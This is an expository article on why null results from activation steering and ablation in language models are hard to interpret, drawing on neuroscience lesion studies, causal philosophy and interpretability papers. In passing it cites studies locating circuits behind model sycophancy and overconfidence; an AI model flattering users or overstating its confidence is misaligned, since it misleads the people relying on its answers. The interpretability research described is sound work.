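# What null steering effects show about where model behaviors are located

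## Interventions on models and brains, and what counts as a null result

In activation steering, researchers add something to a language model's internal state while it runs, and in ablation they remove something. If the model then behaves differently, they have evidence that whatever they altered plays some part in the behavior. Often the intervention produces no measurable change in the behavior under study, which is called a null result.

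Neuroscientists have had the same problem since the nineteenth century. They destroy, silence or stimulate part of an animal's brain and sometimes see no change in its behavior. The logic of their experiments carries over to models quite well, although brains and models differ in ways that change what a null result can mean. Here, "null steering effects" includes failed ablations as well as failed steering in the narrow sense, since both leave the same doubt about where a behavior comes from.

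### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, typically a few thousand) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back to them. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream.

Attention heads and MLP neurons both add to the stream. Attention heads move information from the vectors at earlier tokens to the vector at a later one. MLP (multilayer perceptron, often called "feed-forward") neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron computes a single number from the vector at that position, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. Because layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, what layer 5 writes is often still there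 at layer 20, and several components can write much the same thing.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs through all the layers again to get the next one. "Earlier" can therefore mean an earlier layer or an earlier token, and Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, warn against matching either one to a moment in the brain.

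Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each component computes. Activations are the numbers the model produces while processing a particular text, and the residual stream is made of them.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property that the network represents internally, such as the text being in French or the user sounding angry. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, given by a vector v of length 1. They measure how strongly the feature is present in an activation h by the dot product h·v.

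The easiest way to find v is to average the activations on texts that have the property and subtract the average on texts that lack it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, needed only two or three example requests for each software tool a model could call. They subtracted one tool's average from another's to get a direction from the first tool to the second. Another way is to train a probe, a classifier (normally linear) that predicts the property from the activations. If the probe does well on new examples, the property is decodable, but the model may not use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, trace this distinction between decodability and use back to older debates in neuroscience.

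Both methods require someone to name the property first. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild the residual stream as a sum of learned directions, with only a few of them active at any one time:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a learned direction that serves as a candidate feature, and most of the coefficients a are zero for any given token. Researchers later work out what each d stands for by looking at the texts that activate it or by steering with it. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used autoencoders with about 65,000 such directions per layer on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. Hu and colleagues point out that this decomposition is not unique. An autoencoder's direction is best treated as a hypothesis about what the model represents, and a null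 result may be evidence against that hypothesis without being evidence that the model doesn't represent the property.

### Adding, removing and swapping

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the dose, and a negative α pushes the other way. To remove a direction, researchers project it out, which means subtracting exactly as much of v as the activation contains:

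h′ = h − (h·v)v

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two for simplicity. Take h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The feature's value is the dot product, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering with α = 3 gives (2 + 1.8, 1 + 2.4) = (3.8, 3.4), which raises the value to 5. Projecting out v gives (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which lowers the value to 0. Neither operation changes the part of h perpendicular to v.

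Steering with a negative α subtracts a fixed amount whatever the activation is, so it is not the same as removing the feature. If the feature's value at some token is 0.5 and α is −2, the result is −1.5, which is closer to inverting the feature than to removing it.

Zero is also not the only value to which an ablation can set a feature. Suppose that v averages 1.5 over many texts and that on one other text it takes the value −1:

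| Operation | New activation | Value along v |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Steering, α = 3 | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 |
| Zero ablation (projecting out) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Mean ablation | (1.7, 0.6) | 1.5 |
| Resample ablation | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 |

Researchers apply the same three ablations to whole components, such as the output of an attention head. Zero ablation is the simplest, but if a head's output is normally never near zero, the later layers receive an input unlike any they normally get. Mean ablation keeps the head's typical contribution and removes only what varies from text to text. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with one it produced on a different text.

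Activation patching makes the same swap between two inputs chosen to differ in one respect. The researcher copies an activation from the model's run on the first input into its run on the second, then checks whether the output shifts toward the first run's output. Wu and colleagues did this with pairs of requests that needed different tools. In the two models they tested this way, they found a few attention heads and feed-forward layers whose copied outputs changed which tool the model preferred.

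### The neuroscientist's tools

The oldest method in neuroscience is the permanent lesion, in which an experimenter cuts out, burns or poisons a piece of tissue and sees what the animal can no longer do. Its main weakness is that the rest of the brain changes afterwards. Wurtz (2015), in *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision*, describes monkeys that went blind in part of the visual field after surgeons removed some of the primary visual cortex. Within a month or two, they could detect spots of light there again. An experimenter who first tested those monkeys in the third month might well have recorded a null result.

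Reversible inactivation gets round this by silencing the tissue temporarily and testing the animal right away. A drug such as muscimol acts within minutes and wears off within a day or so. In optogenetics, researchers use a virus or genetic engineering to put light-sensitive proteins into neurons, then switch the cells on or off with light. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) compare the methods in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* and note that optogenetic timing is precise to milliseconds. The main drawback of inactivation is that researchers can't be sure how much tissue they silenced. A small dose may leave enough of the target working for the animal to do the task, while a large one spreads into neighboring areas.

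Electrical stimulation instead adds activity through an electrode. It is fast and easy to time, but the current tends to excite neurons that would not normally fire together.

Studies of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to aim the eyes, show how much the choice of tool matters. When Wurtz and Goldberg destroyed parts of it in monkeys, the deficits were surprisingly small. The animals' eye movements started late and, for a time, varied more in size. On this evidence alone, the colliculus would have looked like a minor contributor to eye movements. But when Hikosaka and Wurtz later silenced it with muscimol, the movements were also wrong in speed, size and direction. Wurtz attributes the difference to timing, since the drug tests came within minutes and the lesion tests days later. Schiller and Stryker got the clearest result by passing current through the same kind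 of neurons, which made the monkeys' eyes jump to the part of the visual field to which those neurons respond.

Quick silencing can also mislead. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) found in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* that mice became much worse at detecting faint patterns when light shut down their visual cortex, and then recovered while the shutdown continued.

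Ablation in models corresponds to lesions and inactivation in brains, and steering corresponds to stimulation. Steering also shares the drawback of stimulation, because a large α can produce a combination of activations that no real text would. Patching has no good counterpart in neuroscience, because nobody can copy the state of a brain area from one trial into another.

In other respects a model is much easier to study than a brain. Researchers can copy it, read every activation, and run it on the same input with and without an intervention, starting from the same state each time. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) write in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's variables "with perfect precision and accuracy". In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed and its activations do not persist after the run, so the slow recovery that confounds lesion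 studies cannot happen. However, the layers after the intervention still respond to the altered stream and can offset some of the damage within the same run.

### Three readings of a null

A network's activations and output are deterministic once the input and the intervention are fixed, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) sets out formally. Exact nulls are therefore rare, since almost any push on the residual stream moves the logits slightly. So "no effect" always means no effect on a particular measure, at the doses and on the inputs the experimenter tried.

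A null result can come from a measure too coarse to detect an effect. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports steering a small Qwen model that had to work out who does what in sentences like "Anna promised Ben to leave". At strengths up to five in either direction, none of the 18 wrong answers under study became right and none of the 14 right ones became wrong. At strength zero, the steering code reproduced the normal scores exactly, which rules out one kind of bug. But counting changed answers would miss any shift in the logits too small to change an answer.

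Steering results can differ sharply even within one model. On Gemma 3 4B, Wu and colleagues' steering switched the model to the chosen tool in 56% of 210 test pairs, compared with 0% without steering. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) steered the same model along a readily decodable direction that tracked whether a gain or loss was still open or already settled, a distinction that affects how much risk people take. The median change in the model's betting choices was zero at every dose tested, from −50 to +150.

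A null result like that one can be read in three ways. The first is that the feature is irrelevant, meaning that it makes no difference to the behavior in any context the claim covers. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) leans toward this reading for a direction representing the audience's expertise, which a probe could decode almost perfectly but which had no effect when steered. The direction might be a by-product that no later layer uses.

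Another part of the system may also take over when researchers disturb the feature. Monkeys with damage to the superior colliculus alone could still detect spots of light, but according to Wurtz, those that had also lost the matching part of the visual cortex stayed blind in that part of the visual field for as long as the experiment lasted. Damaging the colliculus alone therefore gave a null result even though the colliculus could support detection.

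The last possibility is that the intervention never tested the feature. Wurtz writes that "there is no conclusion from negative results" with one method of tracing connections by electrical stimulation, because the current may have failed to excite the right cells for any number of reasons. Steering along a direction in a model can fail in a similar way. Shafran and Geva (2026) found in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* that a model's output is sensitive to only a small set of directions, which changes with the context. Wu and colleagues' successful experiment also contains nulls of this sort, because their steering at the last layer could change only the first token of the answer. Pushing a weather request toward the tool "get_news" raised the score of "get", which the model was about to write anyway, and the model then called "get_weather". At least 45 of the 210 pairs could not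 have switched for this reason, however the model represents its tools.

Walsh and Barkett's null result fits all three readings. Gemma may ignore whether a loss is settled when it places a bet. Walsh and Barkett steered only at the final token position, so attention heads could still fetch the original information from the earlier tokens, which describe the loss. The direction may also have represented the feature poorly. They ran a positive control, a test in which the intervention should work if it works at all, by asking the model to label each scenario "realized" or "paper" while they steered. The share labeled "realized" rose from 14% to about 20% at a dose of +100 and fell to 12% at −100. These shifts are small but in the expected direction. The control is a weak check on whether the steering reached the feature, because the model could barely do the task even without steering, labeling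 only 52% of the scenarios correctly.

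## Necessity, sufficiency and backup causes

When removing a feature leaves a behavior unchanged, it is tempting to conclude that the feature plays no role in it. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The intervention removed the feature completely, wherever the model could have read it.
2. The measure would have shown any change that mattered.
3. Nothing else in the model could do the feature's work once it was gone.
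4. The inputs in the experiment represent every context the claim covers.

Researchers can use controls to support the premises about removal and measurement, as Walsh and Barkett tried to do when they asked Gemma to label its scenarios. The other two premises are harder to check because they concern components and inputs that the experiment did not test.

A researcher can delete exactly the component they meant to delete and still leave most of a feature in place. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, trained a small language model whose feed-forward units compute readable conditions such as "A but not B". One unit in the first layer separated common function words and punctuation from content words. Deleting it had a negligible effect on the model's predictions, changing them by less than 0.001 nats. But projecting the function-word direction out of the whole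 layer's output did 148 times as much damage as projecting out a random direction. Many units carried the feature, so deleting one removed little of it.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) shows how much a count of changed answers, like the one in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, can miss. In one vision-language model, 21 attention heads pushed toward the answer suggested by general knowledge and away from what the image shows. Of the answers that flipped when researchers removed all 21 heads, 85.5% did not flip when they removed any one head alone. But removing a single head did cut the knowledge-based answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits.

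Whether an ablation has a measurable effect also depends on the inputs. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports ablating features in GPT-2 that each respond to a particular name. When that name was the correct answer, its lead fell by 0.67 logits on average. The correct answer's lead hardly changed on other prompts, so testing only those would have missed the effect.

Most of the difficulties with null results attack one of the four premises:

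| Difficulty | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|
| The intervention misses the feature's direction or some of its carriers | Complete removal |
| The measure has a threshold or a ceiling | Sensitive measure |
| Several carriers do the same work all the time | Nothing else could take over |
| Later layers offset an ablation, or a brain recovers from a lesion | Nothing else could take over |
| Stimulating a brain area produces a behavior that survives silencing of the area | Nothing else could take over |
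| Two structures are interchangeable in one task but not in another | Representative contexts |
| The model carries the information but never uses it | None, since the conclusion is true |

In a double dissociation, two interventions impair different tasks. This supports the premises about removal and measurement, because each intervention has had an effect and each measure has detected one.

### Two features and four ways to combine them

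A toy model makes the premise about takeover more precise. Let a and b be features that are on (1) or off (0), and let y be the behavior. The table shows y before and after each intervention.

| Rule for y | Remove a when both are on | Add a when both are off | Remove both when both are on |
|---|---|---|---|
| a OR b | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| a AND b | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| a + b | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 2 → 0 |
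| a + b, capped at 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 |

Write E(b) for the difference that a makes at a given value of b:

E(b) = y(1, b) − y(0, b)

Ablating feature a when both features are on measures E(1), and steering with it when both are off measures E(0). For OR, E(1) = 1 − 1 = 0 and E(0) = 1 − 0 = 1, so ablation misses a cause that has a backup. For AND, E(1) = 1 and E(0) = 0, so steering misses a cause that needs a partner. Feature a is irrelevant only if E(1) and E(0) are both zero.

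With on/off features, the capped sum behaves exactly like OR, but the two differ at in-between values. If b is only 0.4, removing a lowers the capped sum from 1 to 0.4. The cap may also be in the measure rather than the model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. If a model is choosing between two answers and the right one leads by 6 logits, losing 2 of them lowers its probability from 99.8% to 98.2%, which is easy to overlook. If it leads by only 1, the same loss lowers its probability from 73% to 27%. The logit difference falls by 2 in both cases, and it is the measure Heimersheim and Nanda trust most.

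The last column matters because papers use the word "redundant" in conflicting ways. Under OR, removing both features has a larger effect than the two separate removals added together (1 against 0 + 0). Under AND, it has a smaller one (1 against 1 + 1). *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, calls two heads "strongly redundant" because removing both did only about a quarter as much damage as the separate removals added together. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) uses the word the same way for medical models. But if each head could produce the behavior alone, removing both would do more damage than the sum. A joint effect smaller than the sum suggests that the heads depend on each other, or that the first removal left little for the second to damage.

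### Patching in both directions

Researchers can run both tests on the same pair of prompts with activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda take a clean prompt such as "The Colosseum is in" and a corrupted one such as "The Louvre is in". Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the model loses the correct answer. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether the model recovers it. Noising corresponds to removing *a* when both features are on, and denoising to adding *a* when both are off. Noising therefore finds both inputs to an AND and neither input to an OR, while denoising does the reverse.

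Heimersheim and Nanda call an activation "sufficient to restore" a behavior if denoising it brings back the answer, and "necessary to maintain" the behavior if noising it breaks the answer. They illustrate the difference with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron detects the combination and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompt is random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either input word breaks the answer. Denoising the head alone has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing, but denoising the neuron alone restores the answer. The neuron's clean activation already contains everything the earlier parts contributed, so this result doesn't show that those parts are unused.

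Patching also cannot test features that the two prompts share. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching can find components that track which leader the prompt names. But a component that represents that the answer should be a country has much the same activation in both runs, so swapping that activation changes nothing. This null result comes from choosing two prompts that both call for a country.

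### A cause that both tests miss

Running both tests still isn't enough. Take three features and the rule

y = (a AND b) OR c

When all three are on, removing a does nothing because c keeps y on. When all three are off, adding a does nothing because b is missing. But a does matter in one of the four possible settings of b and c:

| b | c | y with a off | y with a on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
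| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ablation tested only the bottom row, and the steering tested only the top row. Noising and denoising between an all-on prompt and an all-off prompt would test the same two rows. Two null results therefore do not prove irrelevance, even if both interventions worked perfectly and the measure was exact.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie called this kind of cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. *Questions on causality and responsibility arising from an outbreak of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* applies the idea to hospital infections, where several factors have to coincide and other combinations could have had the same result. Here, a is not enough without b, a and b together are enough, and c could have produced the same result instead.

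*Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system* describes two quantities from Judea Pearl that measure how often a matters, rather than whether it does. Among cases where a and y are both on, the probability of necessary causation is the share in which y would have been off without a. Among cases where both are off, the probability of sufficient causation is the share in which adding a would have turned y on. Suppose y is on whenever c is on or a and b are both on, and that a, b and c are each on half the time, independently. If a and y are on, then (b, c) is (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), and y needs a only for (1, 0), so the first probability is 1/3. If a and y are off, c must be off and b can be either, so the second is 1/2. An experimenter who sampled contexts at random would find effects quite often, while one who used only the all-on and all-off cases would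 find none.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines the corresponding kinds of irrelevance for inputs to a prediction function. An input is globally irrelevant if the output never depends on it, and locally irrelevant at a point if the output does not depend on it near that point. Global irrelevance implies local irrelevance, but not the reverse. In the capped sum, for example, when a and b are both 1, y stays at 1 through small changes to either, so a is locally irrelevant there but not globally irrelevant.

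Testing more contexts soon takes a lot of compute. Ten other on/off features can be combined in 1,024 ways, although many of these combinations may never occur in real text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a workable compromise for deciding which pieces of a model's weights are unimportant on a given input. The output has to stay the same under many partial and joint removals, some random and some chosen by an optimizer to do as much damage as possible. A null result that holds up under this kind of search for counterexamples is much stronger evidence than one from a single removal.

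### Suzy, Billy and the boulder

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the reasoning behind ablation to the philosopher David Lewis. In Lewis's 1973 account, an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have happened had C happened, and would not have happened had C not happened. An ablation tests the second condition.

The standard counterexample comes from Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and the bottle shatters. If either of them had not thrown, the other's rock would still have shattered it. So the shattering depends on neither throw, although it would be strange to say that neither broke the bottle. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it corresponds to the OR row of the table.

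Now suppose that Suzy's rock hits the bottle first, so Billy's rock misses. Only Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but the bottle would still have broken without it. This is called preemption, because the first cause stops the second from operating. Mueller counts backup heads as an example, since they take over when researchers ablate other attention heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact model, because it does nothing until the other heads are ablated.

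The two cases call for different searches. Under preemption, ablating the first cause activates the second, which a further ablation can then find, but under overdetermination no single ablation shows where to look next. Mueller adds that ordinary ablation will find the first cause under preemption, but this is true only if the backup is imperfect, because a perfect backup would hide both causes. Heimersheim and Nanda note that known backups in language models are imperfect, with one study finding that they compensated for about 70% of the loss, so ablation usually still detects the original component.

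Later definitions of causation deal better with preemption. One by Joseph Halpern, which *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts, allows the investigator to hold other variables at the values they actually had. Billy's rock hit nothing. If that is held fixed and Suzy's throw is removed, the bottle stays intact, so her throw was a cause. Researchers can do the same in a model by freezing a suspected backup at its normal output while they ablate the main component. This method does not help when the rocks land together, because Billy's rock still breaks the bottle when Suzy's throw is removed. In that case, only the two throws together count as the cause.

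Lewis's own repair was to count C as a cause of E if a chain of dependences connects them. Another of Hall's examples is a problem for this rule because it shows that dependence is not always transitive. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and lives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, so the rule counts the boulder as a cause of the survival, even though the hiker would also have lived if there had been no boulder.

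Similarly, a feature in a network may change a later component, and that component may change the output, even though removing the feature leaves the output as it was. Mueller expects this to be common. In such a chain, the output is guaranteed to depend on the feature if every path between them runs through the intermediate component and the feature can push that component to any of its values. A single neuron will rarely meet those conditions, because so many paths go around it. The full residual stream after a layer comes closer, because every path to later layers passes through it, but it is much harder to interpret.

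Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a very small language model. Earlier work had mapped the features that the model uses to continue a numbered list, keeping those whose removal affected the predicted token. One of them promotes the next item in a sequence, but it appeared to have no earlier features feeding into it. Mueller reran the analysis, measuring that feature's activation instead of the predicted token, and found a chain of earlier features. Some detected particular numbers, others sequences of numbers, and others increasing sequences. Someone using the first analysis to find where the model recognizes that it is counting would have missed most of the answer.

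### How often networks have redundant causes

Mueller argues more broadly that intervening on one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. He imagines two neurons that can each raise a third almost to its maximum, so that removing either makes little difference. The two need not represent the same thing. One might detect geographical terms and the other political terms, with both feeding a neuron that predicts country names. They would look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions but not on a more varied one. He recommends using varied inputs, injecting features where they are absent as well as ablating them where they are present, and searching over sets of components.

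Mueller also answers two objections. The first is that missing a few causes is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. He replies that models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions would be biased toward those kinds. The other is that the rock-throwing puzzles assume all-or-nothing events, whereas effects in a network come in degrees. He replies that researchers usually pick a threshold and discard every component below it, which makes the results all-or-nothing again.

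Mueller concedes, however, that as of 2024 nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push toward the same result, their effects will often add, so each one has a measurable effect that ordinary ablation can detect. If that is the usual case, most false nulls of this kind should come from backups or from coarse measures.

The most direct evidence since then is from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They examined connections between components in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, as it completed sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They searched for important connections once by noising and once by denoising. They labeled a connection OR if only denoising found it, AND if only noising did, and ADDER if both did. Cutting one OR connection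 into a component hardly changed the output, but these connections still contributed to performance. On three tasks, removing a circuit damaged performance more if the search had included denoising, even when the circuits had the same number of connections.

The OR connections into a component came almost entirely from parts of the model that do the same job, while AND connections usually joined parts that do different jobs. The OR pattern looks more like two sufficient causes acting at once than like a backup that becomes active only when the first cause is removed. Cutting a connection changes only what the receiving component gets from one sender, so the other senders cannot have changed in response, though layers after the receiver might have.

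Chen and colleagues' labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the denoising search keeps many more than the noising search, ordinary additive connections end up in the OR group, so the team kept the two numbers about equal. The ADDER connections contributed by far the most to the output, which fits Mueller's guess that most causes combine additively.

Results from newer and larger models are similar. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports removing ten components that made Qwen and Llama models overstate their confidence. Removing all ten had a much larger effect than removing any one, but clearly smaller than the sum of the ten separate effects, so single ablations had already revealed causes. Each of the 21 heads in the vision-language model also had its own effect when researchers measured logits.

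*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports ablations of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. Ablating the five strongest in GPT-2-large removed only 3.6% of the model's gain from seeing a sequence a second time, compared with 63.7% in the most affected model. Other heads in GPT-2-large evidently do the same work, but the ablation alone can't show whether they were already doing it or took over afterward. Simultaneous overdetermination therefore has reasonable support for some connections in one small model but remains unproven for features in large models.

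### The dispute over "necessary and sufficient"

Neuroscientists commonly call a brain area necessary for a behavior if silencing it stops the behavior, and sufficient if activating it produces the behavior. In 2018 Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara argued that biologists should use "indispensable" and "inducing" instead of "necessary and sufficient". In logic, "necessary and sufficient" states an equivalence. For example, having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square. No experiment on a gene or a neuron establishes such an equivalence.

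Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of “necessity and sufficiency”*, defended the phrase as shorthand for the results of two experiments, one that takes a function away and one that adds it. A gene can be sufficient but not necessary if another gene does the same job (the OR row), or necessary but not sufficient if it works only in combination (the AND row). Anderson and Sternberg also distinguish permissive causes from instructive ones. Gasoline is permissive because a car needs it to run but does not go faster with a fuller tank. The accelerator is instructive because pressing it makes the car go faster. Removing either stops the car, so only the experiment that adds more can distinguish them.

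They concede that the phrase is less clear for groups of neurons. If activating a group triggers a behavior and silencing it stops the behavior, different cells within the group may be responsible for the two results. A similar problem arises with directions in a model. A steering vector is usually a mixture, so adding it may change the output through one part of the mixture while removing it affects a different part that the model relies on.

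In *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, published in The Transmitter, Grace Lindsay objects to the whole approach. A brainstem structure may be called "sufficient" for a mouse's cries, but the mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords. Deeper in the brain, researchers almost never know all the conditions an effect depends on, and a slightly different experiment can reverse the conclusion. She would rather they modeled those conditions. Her point applies with some force to steering, where success on one set of prompts is little evidence of which other components the feature needed to produce the effect.

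Anderson and Sternberg agree with the Yoshiharas on null results, accepting that a failure to show necessity may reflect redundancy or compensation. They write that a lesion with no effect shows at most that the structure's role is not "essential", meaning that other structures can duplicate it or make up for its loss. A stronger conclusion could have kept researchers from learning what the dentate gyrus, part of the brain's memory system, can do. Several studies had argued that animals can retrieve memories without it. According to *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, researchers who relied only on those studies to plan their work might never have discovered that activating it can be enough to bring a memory back.

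## Interventions that fail to test the feature

A steering intervention can fail to test a feature because it is too weak, has the wrong sign, is applied at the wrong token, or changes activations in a direction that has no effect on later layers.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva derived a formula for what a small push does to a model's output. They measure how strongly the model expresses a concept by adding up the probabilities of the tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Suppose that steering along v with dose α changes the logit of token i by uᵢ. For small doses, u = αJv, where J (the Jacobian) lists how fast each logit changes as the activation changes. The softmax function then changes the token's probability by

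Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

Here pᵢ is the token's original probability and ū is the average logit change across tokens, weighted by token probability. A token gains probability only if its logit change exceeds ū.

To get the change for the whole concept, let r be 1 for tokens that express it and 0 for all others, and add up rᵢpᵢ(uᵢ − ū). That sum is the covariance of r and u, and a covariance is always the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

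change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(u) × σ(r) × corr(u, r)

Shafran and Geva call σ(u) the capacity. It is large when the push changes the logits of likely tokens by different amounts, and zero when the push has no effect on the later layers' output. They call σ(r) the responsiveness. It equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the concept's current probability, so it is largest when P is 50% and close to zero when the model almost never or almost always expresses the concept. They call the correlation the alignment, which is high when the logits that rise most belong to the concept's tokens.

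For example, suppose a model completes "My favorite drink is" with "tea" (50%), "water" (30%), "coffee" (15%) or "espresso" (5%), and the last two express the concept of coffee. The concept's probability is 20%, so the responsiveness is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. A push that raises both coffee logits by 1 per unit of dose and leaves the others unchanged also has a capacity of 0.4, and its alignment is 1. The formula therefore predicts a gain of 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.16 per unit of dose. At a dose of 0.1, it predicts a rise from 20% to 21.6%, and the exact answer is 21.65%. At a dose of 1, it is less accurate, predicting 36% when the exact answer is 40%.

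The table compares this push with some less successful ones:

| Situation | Logit changes (tea, water, coffee, espresso) | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change per unit of dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-aimed push | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | +0.16 |
| Push that raises every logit equally | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.40 | undefined | 0 |
| Push that raises "water" | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.46 | 0.40 | −0.33 | −0.06 |
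| Well-aimed push, coffee already at 2% | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 | +0.02 |
| Well-aimed push, coffee already at 98% | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 | +0.02 |

Raising every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Raising the logit for "water" lowers the probability of "coffee". When "coffee" starts at 2% or 98%, the push is still in exactly the right direction but has only about an eighth of its original effect. Its capacity also falls, because it no longer separates two groups of tokens that are both likely.

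Shafran and Geva measured these factors in four models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) for 50 concepts, ranging from expressions of trust to geographic locations. For each concept, GPT-4.1-mini wrote sentences that expressed it and neutral sentences. The researchers defined the concept's tokens as those that appeared only in the first set, and its direction as the difference between the average activations on the two sets.

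The output was sensitive to a median of 23 to 47 effective directions, depending on the model, or 0.7% to 1.2% of the residual stream's dimensions. A difference-of-means direction had 90% more capacity than a random direction, and a linear probe had 38% more.

Responsiveness limits what steering along any direction can do. As long as the text stayed fluent, the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely received about 94.5% of the probability that steering added. Random directions gave a similar result, so the limit seems to come mostly from the context. The limit still leaves many options, since 2.5% of Llama's vocabulary is about 3,200 tokens, but steering rarely produces a word that was implausible in the context.

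In early layers, the direction that best promoted a concept in one context was nearly orthogonal to the best direction for the same concept in another. Even in later layers, a direction taken from a different context had at most 40% of the alignment of the best direction from the context being tested.

Shafran and Geva then took 16,000 passages of web text and pushed along each concept's direction at one of the last eight tokens. They compared cases where a factor was in its top quarter with cases where it was in its bottom quarter. Low capacity alone reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness alone by 95%, while low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering toward a concept suppressed that concept. Some of this follows directly from multiplying the factors, but the formula is exact only for tiny pushes, and the experiment shows that it is still a useful guide for larger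 ones. Exactly one factor was low in 26% to 31% of the compared cases, so a push can easily fail because of one factor even when the others are not low.

The same analysis helps explain why probes often make poor steering directions. When Shafran and Geva restricted each probe to the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive, median steering scores rose by between 17% (Llama) and 118% (Gemma), while accuracy at detecting the concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Evidently, several directions can carry much the same information, and an ordinary probe may use one that has little effect on the output. A null result from steering along that direction would then reflect the choice of probe and would not show that the feature has no effect.

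### Features that detect and features that drive

Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature often fails to produce more of the kind of text that activates it, though researchers who label features by those texts often expect it to. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) showed why in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, where they distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make the model write particular words.

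They give each feature an input score and an output score, both based on the 20 tokens that its direction would promote most if it went straight to the model's output. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much the probability of the list's top-ranked token rises, adjusting for its rank.

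Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored highly on both.

One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at low and medium doses had no visible effect on a story that began "She saw a". At a high dose, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature affected what follows "primary" rather than how often the model writes it, so counting occurrences of "primary" would have missed the effect. By contrast, a feature in layer 22 with an output score of 0.81 made the model continue with a girl in the crowd whose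 hair was a mess.

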